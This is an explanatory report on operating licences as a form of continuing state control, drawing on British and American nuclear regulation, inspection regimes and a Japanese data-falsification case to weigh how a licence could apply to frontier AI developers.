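# Operating licences as continuing state control: nuclear power, telecommunications and frontier AI

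## What an operating licence is and how it differs from ownership

An operating licence is permission from a public authority to carry on an activity that the law otherwise forbids, and the holder must meet certain conditions to keep it. Governments license activities that could hurt people far outside the company, such as running a nuclear reactor, and activities that use up something other people need, such as transmitting by radio. The firm that holds the licence, the licensee, typically owns its plant, hires its staff and keeps its profits, but the state can inspect the activity, tighten the conditions and order it to stop.

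A few private companies now build the most capable AI systems. A government that wants a say in how they do it could license them, buy their shares or put its own people on their boards. Of these options, the licence has the most parts.

### The parts of a licence

Nuclear and telecommunications licences share a legal structure. A statute prohibits an activity for everyone. An authority then permits a particular applicant to do it, attaches conditions, checks whether the licensee meets them, and can revoke the permission.

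Britain's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* makes it a crime to install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site without a nuclear site licence. The regulator may add conditions to the licence at any time. The US Atomic Energy Act 1954, set out in the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), forbids anyone to make, possess or use a reactor without a federal licence, whose conditions the nuclear regulator sets by rule. The US Communications Act 1934 forbids anyone to transmit by radio without a federal licence. Under the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), that licence gives the holder the use of a channel for a limited period "but not the ownership thereof".

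Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, running a reactor without a licence is itself an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison in England and Wales, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the reactor was dangerous. Whether an operator needs a nuclear site licence depends on whether the plant falls within the Act's definition, not on how hazardous it is. The Act excludes reactors that form part of a ship or other means of transport, and since September 2024 it has also excluded fusion plants.

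Applicants must show that they qualify before they receive a licence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), tells applicants to show that the site is suitable, that they control it, and that they have the staff and management to run it safely. The American nuclear statute requires applicants to be equipped to meet the regulator's safety standards, to agree to observe them, and to agree to hand over technical information about what they do. The test for radio is much looser. Under the U.S. Code's *Licenses*, the Federal Communications Commission grants a station licence if doing so serves "public convenience, interest, or necessity". A British nuclear site licence lasts indefinitely, while an American commercial reactor licence lasts at most forty years from the authorisation to start operating, after which the regulator can renew it.

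The state keeps control after it grants a licence through licence conditions, which are binding duties attached to the licence. In Britain, breaching a condition is a crime both for the licensee and for the person working on the site who committed the breach. The regulator must attach whatever conditions it thinks necessary or desirable for safety (in practice a standard set of 36), and can vary or revoke any of them later. Under the U.S. Code, every American reactor licence remains subject to change when Congress amends the Act or the regulator issues new rules. In both countries, a company that accepts a licence therefore also accepts terms that may be set later.

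The regulator supervises the licensee through inspectors and through hold points, which are stages the licensee may not pass without the regulator's consent. The Office for Nuclear Regulation typically sets them at the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, at the arrival of nuclear fuel, and at first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each one, the licensee submits a safety case, a documented argument that the next step is safe, and waits for a decision. The regulator therefore decides before the hazard grows, when refusing consent still costs fairly little.

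Withdrawal can be temporary (suspension) or permanent (revocation). The British regulator may revoke a site licence "at any time", after consulting the environment agency. The American regulator needs grounds, such as a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence, or newly discovered facts that would have justified refusing the licence.

Revoking a nuclear plant's licence is an awkward sanction because the radioactive material remains on site. British law therefore lets the regulator give safety directions to the former licensee for as long as the licensee remains legally responsible for the site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still discourages removing a licence during that period, because it considers directions a weaker and less flexible form of control than licence conditions. A regulator facing a dangerous plant will usually prefer a shutdown order, which is a binding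 instruction to stop an operation, whether or not the licence remains in force.

### What a licence is not

People often use "licensing" for other kinds of government control over companies, and a one-off approval is the easiest of these to confuse with a licence. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation offers reactor vendors a voluntary review of a design before anyone has chosen a site for it, called generic design assessment. The conclusions generally hold for ten years. But the approval gives the vendor no right to build the design anywhere, and it places no continuing duties on anyone at a working plant. An authority that grants this kind of approval has most of its leverage before granting it.

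Registration requires less of a firm than licensing does. The firm tells the authority who it is and what it does, and the authority adds it to a list, which the government can use if it later wants to inspect or legislate. The authority doesn't judge whether the firm is competent, and a firm that has filled in the form correctly can generally start work.

A contract binds the state as well as the company. If a government buys a service and writes safety terms into the contract, it normally can't change those terms without the company's consent unless the contract allows it. If the company breaches them, the government's usual remedy is to claim damages or end the contract. American nuclear law uses some of the language of contract, in that applicants "agree" to standards and disclosures, but the regulator can change the standards afterwards. In radio law, the U.S. Code's *Waiver by license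 of claims to particular frequency or of electromagnetic spectrum* requires applicants to give up any claim against the government's regulatory power based on previous use of a frequency.

The last alternative is a general rule with fines. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and it applies to nuclear sites alongside the licence. Under that general duty, an ordinary factory can open without prior permission, and the authorities can prosecute if an inspector later finds a breach. Inspectors can also serve notices prohibiting a dangerous activity, so the power to stop an activity isn't unique to licensing. The difference is that under a general rule the state must first find and establish a problem, whereas a licence applicant must show that its plant is safe before it can run it.

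### What the licence attaches to

What a licence attaches to determines which changes require the company to go back to the regulator. A British nuclear licence attaches to a site, and names one company, one defined piece of land and the installations on it. If the company wants to extend the boundary or add a type of installation the licence doesn't cover, the Office for Nuclear Regulation has to grant a new licence and revoke the old one at the same time. The same happens when another company takes over the site, because the licence isn't transferable.

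Other licences, such as a bank's authorisation and many permissions to run a telephone network, attach to a company and follow it wherever it does business. The regulator then mainly considers whether the firm is fit to carry on the activity at all. British nuclear licensing is partly like this, since the regulator examines the applicant's board, finances and staffing as well as its land.

A product licence covers something that many people will use in many places, such as a medicine. It suits cases where the danger comes from the design and every copy is alike, but it gives the authority less control over what each user does with the product.

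A spectrum licence covers a radio frequency, usually within a stated area. The licensee may own the masts and the land under them, but it doesn't own the frequency. Congress had already separated use from ownership in the *Radio Act of 1927*, and it did so again in the 1934 Act, under which no licence creates any right beyond its own "terms, conditions, and periods". Spectrum is probably the clearest case of a state keeping an asset while private firms make money from it.

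### Ownership as the rival source of control

Lawmakers have sometimes treated ownership as a substitute for a licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Government owned stations*, radio stations that the US government owns and operates don't need a licence, and the President assigns their frequencies. When Parliament first passed the 1965 Act, the section on *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations* exempted "the Authority", the state's own atomic energy body, from the ban on unlicensed reactors. The ban no longer includes that exemption, and Sellafield Ltd, which belongs to a public body, now holds a site licence just as a private operator would. The British experience suggests that a state that owns a plant may still want a separate regulator with power over it.

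A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Ordinary shares usually carry one vote each and a claim on any dividends. Someone with more than half the votes can normally elect and remove the directors. A smaller holder can vote and persuade, and can sometimes block changes that need a larger majority, such as rewriting the company's constitution. Some shares carry no vote, and a golden share carries a veto over specified corporate decisions with little or no economic stake. Even a majority owner rarely has a legal right to instruct operating staff directly. It works through the directors and replaces them if they refuse. British nuclear regulation deliberately increases this separation between ownership and operational control. A licensee with a parent company has to show the Office for Nuclear Regulation that the licensee, not the parent, is the "controlling mind" on the site, although the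 parent may decide strategic matters such as funding. The French state, for instance, owns most of EDF Energy's British reactors through its electricity company, but the British regulator has the authority to consent to what happens at those reactors.

A board seat makes its holder one of the directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and set the company's strategy. Directors see internal papers and can object before a decision is made. But each director normally has one vote, so a government with one seat out of nine can be outvoted on every decision. Directors also owe their legal duties to the company, so a government's nominee can't simply carry out the government's wishes when they conflict with the company's interests. At a British nuclear site, prosecutors can also charge a director whose consent or neglect led to a safety offence. Nuclear licensees must report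 to the regulator any change in ownership of 5% or more, and smaller changes if the new owner gains the right to appoint a director.

Licensing law can also give the state something close to ownership. Under the U.S. Code, once the American regulator has revoked a reactor licence, it may enter the plant and run it in cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety. The government must pay just compensation for the use.

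### What "inside the facility" means for AI

For AI, the facility is usually a data centre, a building full of computers with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Both training and inference take place there. In training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights combine, together make up the working model. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

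Frontier AI has no close equivalent of a reactor site. A British nuclear licensee needs full control of its land, including the right of exclusive occupation, whereas an AI developer may rent its computers from another company and spread its work over several data centres. The model's weights are a file, so someone with access to them can copy them to another building, possibly in another country, and run the model there. A licence could attach to the data centre, the developer or the model, but each choice would leave something uncovered.

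Ownership and licensing differ in how directly and how quickly they let a state change what happens inside a facility. A government worried about a particular AI system might want to halt a training run, require a safeguard before the company offers the model to customers, or stop inference altogether. With a majority of the shares, it could replace the directors and wait for the new ones to give the order. With a single board seat, it could argue for the order but might be outvoted. As a licensing authority, it could give the order itself if the statute covers the activity, its inspectors know what is happening, and the courts let the order stand.

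## How nuclear licences set conditions and change them

Britain and the United States both write safety requirements into their reactor licences. British conditions mostly set goals and leave the licensee to work out how to meet them, while American licences contain many numerical limits, test intervals and repair deadlines. This difference affects what happens when equipment breaks.

### Goals and powers in the British licence

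The 36 standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to a site licence range from marking the site boundary (condition 2) to decommissioning (condition 35). In ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), most of them require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, emergencies or maintenance. Under the training condition, the licensee writes a scheme that suits its plant, and ONR judges whether the scheme is adequate and whether staff follow it. The condition itself doesn't list any courses or qualifications. In its guidance for inspectors, ONR stresses that the licensee decides what the arrangements contain and remains responsible for safety.

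A few conditions are more specific. Every licensee must have a nuclear safety committee to advise it, with at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operation. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons.

Goals as loose as "adequate arrangements" would be hard to enforce by themselves, so the conditions also give ONR a set of powers:

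- With a specification, ONR names the documents, activities or stages that it wants to control.
- With a consent, it allows the licensee to go ahead with something that would otherwise have to wait.
- With an approval, it fixes an arrangement in place, and the licensee then can't alter that arrangement unless ONR approves the change.
- With a direction, it orders the licensee to do something, such as halt a modification or shut down a process.

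ONR must exercise these powers in writing, and it can later revise or withdraw a consent, approval or direction. It can also choose how far to use them. For example, it may ask to approve all, part or none of a site's training scheme. It can therefore leave a well-run site largely to its own arrangements and closely control a badly run one without amending either licence. If ONR notifies the licensee that it considers a supervisor of safety-related work unfit, that person must stop doing the job. Some powers let ONR relax a requirement, for instance by agreeing to a longer interval between maintenance checks.

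ONR creates a hold point by specifying that the licensee needs its consent to proceed. Condition 19 requires the licensee to divide the construction of new plant into stages where appropriate, and ONR can specify that the licensee must not start work or move to the next stage without its consent. Condition 21 does the same for commissioning, the tests that show a newly built plant works as designed. Under condition 4, ONR can keep nuclear fuel for a new installation off the site until it is satisfied. Once commissioning is complete, ONR can call for the plant's safety case and withhold consent to operate.

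These hold points allow the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to grant the licence early. An applicant doesn't need a finished safety report on construction to receive a licence, but it needs one before starting any building work that matters to nuclear safety. ONR considers this an advantage because the project then develops under licence conditions from the beginning.

Once a plant is running, condition 22 controls changes to it. The licence defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. The licensee must sort proposed modifications by their importance to safety and document why each is safe. ONR can require its consent at each stage of a modification, or direct the licensee to halt one already under way.

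Condition 36 applies much the same method to the company itself. The licensee must keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and it must assess any reorganisation that could affect safety before carrying it out. ONR can halt a reorganisation, including a round of job cuts, just as it can halt a change to a pump. It can therefore block staffing decisions that most companies leave to managers and, ultimately, the board, and it doesn't need to own shares in the company to do so.

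The British licence contains firm operating limits, but the licensee writes them. Under condition 23, the licensee must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and identify the limits that keep the operation safe. It must obey these limits, called operating rules, at all times. ONR can approve the rules it considers important, and the licensee cannot then loosen them on its own. Condition 27 also forbids the licensee to operate a plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety devices are connected and in good working order. A British operator may therefore have to stop without waiting for an order, although someone has to judge which devices are sufficient.

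Safety cases go out of date as equipment ages and engineers learn more about how plants fail. Condition 15 therefore requires the licensee to review and reassess its safety cases periodically. The condition doesn't set an interval, but ONR can require a review, choose what it covers and set a deadline for the report. Since a British site licence never expires, these reviews provide the regular re-examination that renewal would otherwise require.

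### Limits and amendments in the American licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a reactor's most important limits in its technical specifications. These form Appendix A to the operating licence (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, 2013). Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) requires each applicant to propose specifications derived from its safety analysis, the study of how the plant would behave in an accident. If that analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, for example, the NRC will impose that figure as the limit.

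Some of the specifications are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. Others are limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment that must be working. An operator that falls below the minimum must shut down the reactor or follow whatever remedial steps the specifications allow. The specifications also include surveillance requirements, which list the tests and inspections the operator must carry out.

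A licensee can change other parts of its plant without asking the NRC first if the change passes the tests in section 50.59. The main test is whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. If it would, or if the change would alter the technical specifications, the licensee has to apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC's decision. Both countries therefore let operators make minor changes alone, but a federal regulation defines those changes in the United States, while a British licensee defines them in its own arrangements, which ONR can inspect and, if it chooses, approve.

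Existing rules allow the NRC to renew an American operating licence for up to 20 years at a time, and the applicant must show how it will manage the ageing of the plant. In July 2026 the NRC proposed allowing renewals of up to 40 years. According to Power Magazine, the NRC says that Congress chose the original 40-year limit for antitrust and financial reasons, not as an estimate of when a reactor would become unsafe.

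### What happens when a diesel generator fails

A nuclear plant needs electricity to run its safety systems, even when the reactor is off. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators take over. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for reactors designed by Westinghouse, published in 2021, provide template rules for these generators, and each plant adapts these rules. The template covers a plant with two connections to the grid and two diesel generators.

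The operator typically has to start each diesel every 31 days. Every 184 days, it has to show that the diesel can reach the right voltage and frequency within ten seconds. Every 18 months, it has to run the diesel for 24 hours. Suppose that one diesel fails its monthly test at 9 a.m. on a Monday, while the reactor is at full power. The template then sets the following timetable:

1. By 10 a.m. on Monday, the operator must check that both grid connections are live and correctly set up. It must repeat the check at least every eight hours.
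2. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it must either establish that the fault doesn't also affect the other diesel, or start the other diesel to show that it works.
3. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the failure, it must have the broken diesel working again.
4. If it misses that deadline, it must have the reactor in hot standby by 3 p.m. on Thursday, with the chain reaction stopped but the plant still hot.
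5. By 9 p.m. on Thursday, it must have cooled the plant further, to the state that engineers call hot shutdown.

A second fault can shorten the timetable. Suppose the failed diesel supports one of a pair of safety pumps, and the other pump is already out of service. After discovering this, the operator has four hours before it must treat both pumps as out of service. The pumps' own deadlines, which are usually shorter, then apply.

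The reactor has to stop even if the NRC does nothing. The company accepted the timetable when it accepted the licence, and it would breach the licence if the reactor were still at full power on Thursday evening. To keep the reactor running, the company has to persuade the NRC to amend the licence or agree not to enforce the deadline. The NRC's formal process for agreeing not to enforce it is the notice of enforcement discretion, which a critic of the agency describes in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*.

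The deadlines come from a design principle called the single failure criterion, under which a safety function should still work if any one component fails. The NRC explained in 1980 that its specifications preserve this margin by requiring all the duplicate components to be in working order. With one diesel broken, the plant can still cope with an emergency, but perhaps not if something else fails too. The template therefore allows less time as the plant loses more of its power sources:

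| Power sources out of service | Time to restore at least one |
|---|---|
| One grid connection | 72 hours |
| One diesel | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours |
| One grid connection and one diesel | 12 hours |
| Both diesels | 2 hours |
| Three or more sources | None: the operator must follow the general shutdown rule immediately |

Individual plants can have different deadlines. The NRC's specifications for one plant allow seven days to repair a diesel. A temporary note extends this to 14 days if the diesel is out of service only because workers have drained its fuel storage tank to clean and coat it. The template also lets plants replace several fixed deadlines with ones they calculate from the risk at the time, but not when both diesels have failed.

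The shutdown happens in steps because stopping a reactor carries its own risks. The NRC (2001) explained a similar timetable for a different safety system by saying that operators need enough time to shut down "in an orderly manner and without challenging plant systems". The NRC has also compared the risk of shutting down a reactor that has faulty safety equipment with the risk of letting it run. The result depended largely on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the supply of feedwater, the water that a reactor's heat turns into steam. The value of an automatic stop therefore depends on the quality of the analysis behind it, which for a reactor can draw on many years of operating records.

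The timetable also depends on the operator, because the 72 hours begin when it finds that the diesel doesn't work. A company that skipped the monthly test or falsified the result could keep the plant running without starting the 72-hour count.

### Who has to justify a new demand

Both regulators can impose new requirements on existing plants, but American law makes this harder. Under the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109), the NRC generally has to show that a change to an existing plant's equipment, design or procedures would substantially increase protection, and that the extra protection justifies the cost, before it can require the change.

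The backfit rule has exceptions. The NRC doesn't have to weigh costs when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, which is the minimum level of safety the law requires, or when it redefines what counts as adequate. It also doesn't have to weigh them when a plant is failing to comply with its existing licence or rules. The rule therefore matters most for improvements to plants that already meet the minimum.

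The case for the rule is that a company may have spent billions of dollars on a design the NRC approved, and investors would be reluctant to fund plants if the agency could demand expensive changes whenever its staff had a new idea. The case against it is that some worthwhile improvements have benefits that are hard to measure, particularly those that reduce the risk of a very rare accident. The critic in EFMR's slides also objects that the NRC must do a formal analysis before it adds a requirement but usually does none before it tolerates a breach of an existing one. The White House has pushed further in the industry's favour. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to set stringent thresholds for design changes while a reactor is under construction.

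Britain's general duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable also involves weighing costs against benefits, but the licensee has to do this itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges the result against the law, its own guidance and what it recognises as good practice. Good practice changes over time, so if other operators adopt a safer method, a licensee that keeps the old one may have to explain why switching wouldn't be reasonably practicable, even if its licence hasn't changed. For improvements beyond the legal minimum, the burden of proof is on the regulator in the United States and on the licensee in Britain.

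An open-ended duty can also lead companies to spend too much on small risks. A government-commissioned review in 2025 found that Britain's nuclear sector was too cautious and that its safety cases had become longer, more technical and more complex, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). The United States has a similar but narrower duty, to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing it with a system based on explicit dose limits. Power Magazine reports that officials considered the existing standard open-ended and subjective at very low doses.

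### Which style copes better with new technology

The American rules developed around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Most of the section on what an application must contain dates from 1968, and parts of it assume a light-water design. Companies with other kinds of reactors have often had to ask for exemptions from rules that don't fit their designs. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July 2026 that the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies" and called exemptions inefficient and unpredictable.

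Detailed rules can obstruct improvements to conventional reactors too. Power Magazine reports that an operator may need a licence amendment to use a more accurate computer model, only because it departs from the method described in the plant's safety analysis. The NRC acknowledges that some design changes it had to approve during the construction of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, may not have mattered to safety.

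The NRC is adding more goal-based licensing options. Part 53, a set of rules in force since April 2026, lets developers of any type of reactor choose how to show that they meet safety objectives. Stephenson Harwood's *Redesigning nuclear regulation* (2026) notes that this resembles ONR's long-standing approach. The NRC's July proposals would also let applicants offer alternatives to fixed numerical criteria under the older rules. Britain, by contrast, is adapting its existing licensing system to new reactors rather than creating a separate one.

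On this evidence, goal-setting works better than detailed rules when technology is changing. It is fairly strong evidence that detailed rules were getting in the way when a regulator that relied on them for decades starts offering goal-based alternatives. But goal-setting needs a regulator whose staff can judge whether a safety case is sound, which is harder when the technology is new and the developer knows far more about it than anyone else. Goals also make it less clear when an operator has to stop, because a company and its regulator are more likely to disagree about whether an arrangement is "adequate" than about whether a fixed time limit, such as 72 hours, has passed.

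A licence can combine the two styles, as condition 23 of the British licence already does to some extent. The licensee works out the limits for its own plant, the regulator approves the important ones, and the licensee must then obey them without further instruction. A frontier AI licence could work the same way. The developer would propose limits for a training run and the steps it must take if the run exceeds them, and the regulator could approve new limits as training methods changed, without waiting for new legislation. The hard part would be choosing what to measure, because AI researchers don't yet have a test of whether a model is safe to keep training that is as simple and reliable as starting a nuclear plant's diesel generator to check that it works.

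## How nuclear inspectors find out what happens inside a plant

Repair deadlines like the one for diesel generators are only useful if someone finds the fault. Since 2000, the NRC has supervised working American reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors examine the plant, and the owner reports statistics about it. The NRC grades the results by colour and responds according to a published table.

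### Where the evidence comes from

A resident inspector works for the regulator and is stationed permanently at a licensed site. The NRC has two at each operating plant. Under federal rules, the licensee must give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant as its own staff, and must not announce that an inspector has arrived. Residents watch the operators in the control room, follow repairs, witness equipment tests and read the plant's records of faults. Residents who spend years at one plant may start to see it as its staff do, so the NRC expects them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another plant.

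Resident inspectors carry out many of the baseline inspections, the minimum programme that every plant receives however well it performs. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Inspectors check samples because they can't check everything. For example, they might review a set number of recent repairs, concentrating on the equipment that matters most in an accident.

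The owner supplies the rest of the evidence. It submits nearly two dozen performance indicators, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear. One indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns and changes from green to white if there are more than three in 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year.

### How the NRC grades a finding

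When inspectors find a more than minor failing by a licensee, the NRC usually estimates how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. Analysts do this with a computer model of the plant that combines the probabilities of many possible equipment failures and human errors.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
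| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Some failings, such as a poor emergency plan, don't change the chance of core damage, and the NRC grades them with separate guidance.

Suppose a resident inspector reads the repair records for a diesel generator and realises that a mechanic fitted the wrong part 36 days ago. The diesel has since passed its monthly test, which lasts about an hour, but it would have failed after several hours of real use. With invented numbers, the NRC would handle the case roughly like this:

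1. The inspector confirms that the company failed to meet a requirement, that it could have prevented the failure, and that the problem is more than minor.
2. The inspector works through a set of screening questions. The diesel was unable to do its job for much longer than the 72 hours the licence allows, so the case goes to a risk analyst.
3. The analyst runs the risk model twice. With both diesels working, the chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 a year. With one diesel out of action, it is 8 in 100,000. The difference is 6 in 100,000, but the fault lasted only a tenth of a year, so the increase is 0.6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 170,000. That makes the finding white.
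4. The NRC sends the company its preliminary finding. The company can dispute it, perhaps by arguing that operators would have had time to repair the diesel in an emergency.
5. If the finding stays white, the NRC carries out an extra inspection of what caused the fault and whether the company has fixed it.

If the inspector had noticed the part five weeks later, the increase would have doubled and the finding would have been yellow. The grade gets worse the longer a fault goes unnoticed, so a company has a reason to look for its own faults.

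The scale measures risk, so a plant can receive a serious finding even if no accident follows. In a letter to a plant that had temporarily lost the system cooling its shut-down reactor, the NRC acknowledged that there was "no actual safety consequence", because operators had restored the cooling in time. It still made a preliminary finding above green. The colours are less precise than they look, because the result depends on assumptions about how often equipment fails and how quickly people react. A small change in those assumptions can move a borderline finding to another colour.

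### The action matrix

The NRC combines inspection findings and performance indicators in a table called the action matrix. Each reactor sits in one of five columns, and the column largely determines what the NRC does next. In simplified form:

| Column | Typical reason | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All results are green | Baseline inspections only; the company fixes its own problems |
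| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result, or three white results in one area of safety | A broader extra inspection |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red result, or several yellow ones | A large team inspection, with headquarters involved and formal orders possible |
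| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the company to run the plant safely | The plant may not operate until the NRC agrees |

The "cornerstones" are the seven areas of safety that the process covers, such as the systems that limit an accident and the barriers that contain radioactive material.

The matrix makes it harder for the NRC to notice a problem and do nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* describes the earlier system, under which the agency rated each reactor about once every two years and did little about the bad ones except observe them. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on the NRC's watch list. The agency now rates every reactor every three months.

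Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has a similar process. In April 2025 it moved reactor 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from the first response category to the second because of the reactor's performance indicators over the previous year, according to the agency's annual report, *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026). Inspectors spent two days on an additional inspection in May, and the NRA moved the reactor back to the first category in July.

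### Hours, staff and fees

When the American process began, the baseline programme required about 2,165 inspection hours a year at each site (slightly more than one full-time job), according to a staff paper cited in an NRC commissioner's vote.

The NRC has since cut the programme. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that in 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. The commissioners voted for further cuts in March 2026. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in baseline hours at 38%, including the 2025 changes and changes then proposed for security inspections.

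Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but the NRC eliminated five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into other procedures. It also kept the team inspection of how well a company finds and fixes its own problems but cut the team from four inspectors to two, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. By 2028, licensees will replace the NRC in leading the drills in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

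The NRC argues that plants perform better than they did in 2000 and that some inspections took many hours but found very little. Critics worry about companies policing themselves. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed out in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) that self-inspections had overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. An NRC staff member said the agency's inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find."

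The NRC's evidence is weaker than it seems, because an inspection that finds nothing may still have made the company more careful. It will also be hard to judge the cuts by counting future findings, because the commissioners simultaneously changed the test for whether an issue is more than minor (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). If the new test screens out more issues, findings will fall even if the plants get no safer.

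The agency's headcount also fell, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Nine in ten of those who left had resigned or retired, and most of the people the auditors asked weren't worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. Commissioner Bradley Crowell was more pessimistic, telling senators that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, and that many of those leaving were senior experts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Seven resident inspector offices fell below 90% of full staffing in 2025, although the NRC described this as an improvement on earlier years.

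Licensees pay for nearly all of this, because federal law requires the NRC to recover almost its whole budget through fees. For each operating reactor, the owner pays an annual fee of roughly $5 million, plus an hourly rate, recently a little over $300, for inspections and reviews of that plant. At that rate, 2,165 hours of inspection a year would cost somewhat more than $650,000, roughly what a large reactor earns from selling electricity in a day. The fees are a small part of the cost of running a plant, though the company's staff also spend time preparing for inspectors and answering their questions.

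Charging licensees spares taxpayers from funding the inspectors but doesn't protect the regulator from politicians. Congress still sets the NRC's budget, and the White House proposed cutting it by 8.1% for 2027. Executive Order 14300 also limits the fees the NRC can collect if it misses licensing deadlines, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

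### How Britain decides which sites need attention

Britain's ONR relies more on its inspectors' judgement. It assigns each licensed site a site inspector who visits regularly but doesn't usually work there full time, and it sends specialists to check particular licence conditions. Inspectors rate what they find green, amber or red based on how far the licensee's arrangements fall short and how firmly ONR needs to act, not on a calculated chance of core damage.

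ONR then gives each site one of three attention levels: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. A higher level brings more inspections and more involvement by senior staff. Sellafield's oldest waste stores have spent years above the routine level, largely because of the hazard they contain and how long it will take to empty them. The American matrix would suit such a site badly because it grades failings at working reactors. ONR can also respond to problems that are hard to put into a risk model, such as weak management. But a British licensee can't predict the regulator's response as easily as an American one can, and outsiders can't easily tell whether ONR has been too lenient. ONR recovers most of its costs from the industry.

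### When the licensee's data is false

Inspectors see only a sample of the work at a plant, so both regulators depend heavily on the licensee's own records. The NRC learned the danger of this at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the plant's owner gave it false information about inspections of the reactor's lid. A more recent case in Japan involved computer calculations, which are harder to check on a plant visit.

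Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant is in a part of central Japan where scientists expect a huge earthquake. The company shut down its reactors in 2011, at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. In 2014 and 2015 it applied for the safety reviews it needed to restart two of them. Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, which determines how strong its buildings and equipment must be. Its estimate was 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) approved it in September 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

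Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the set closest to the average. In fact, employees picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. This would have been hard to spot from the finished documents, because the 20 waves did have the average that Chubu claimed. A reviewer would have needed to see the simulations that Chubu left out.

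The committee found that the falsification had begun by 2012. It also found that staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart, and that those managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

The NRA found out from a whistleblower, who contacted its reporting scheme for nuclear safety concerns in February 2025. Officials interviewed the informant and began questioning Chubu in May, and on 18 December the company told them that its internal investigation had confirmed misconduct. Chubu made the problem public on 5 January 2026.

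On 14 January the NRA stopped reviewing the two restart applications because it could no longer trust the documents. It also stopped work on Chubu's other Hamaoka applications, except those that would directly reduce risk at the plant, and opened an inspection of how the company had prepared its data. The same day it used its statutory power to demand a report. The order, NRA's *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律第６７条第１項の規定に基づく報告の徴収について* (2026), gave Chubu until 31 March to set out the facts and told it to report the causes and its planned corrections as soon as it had established them.

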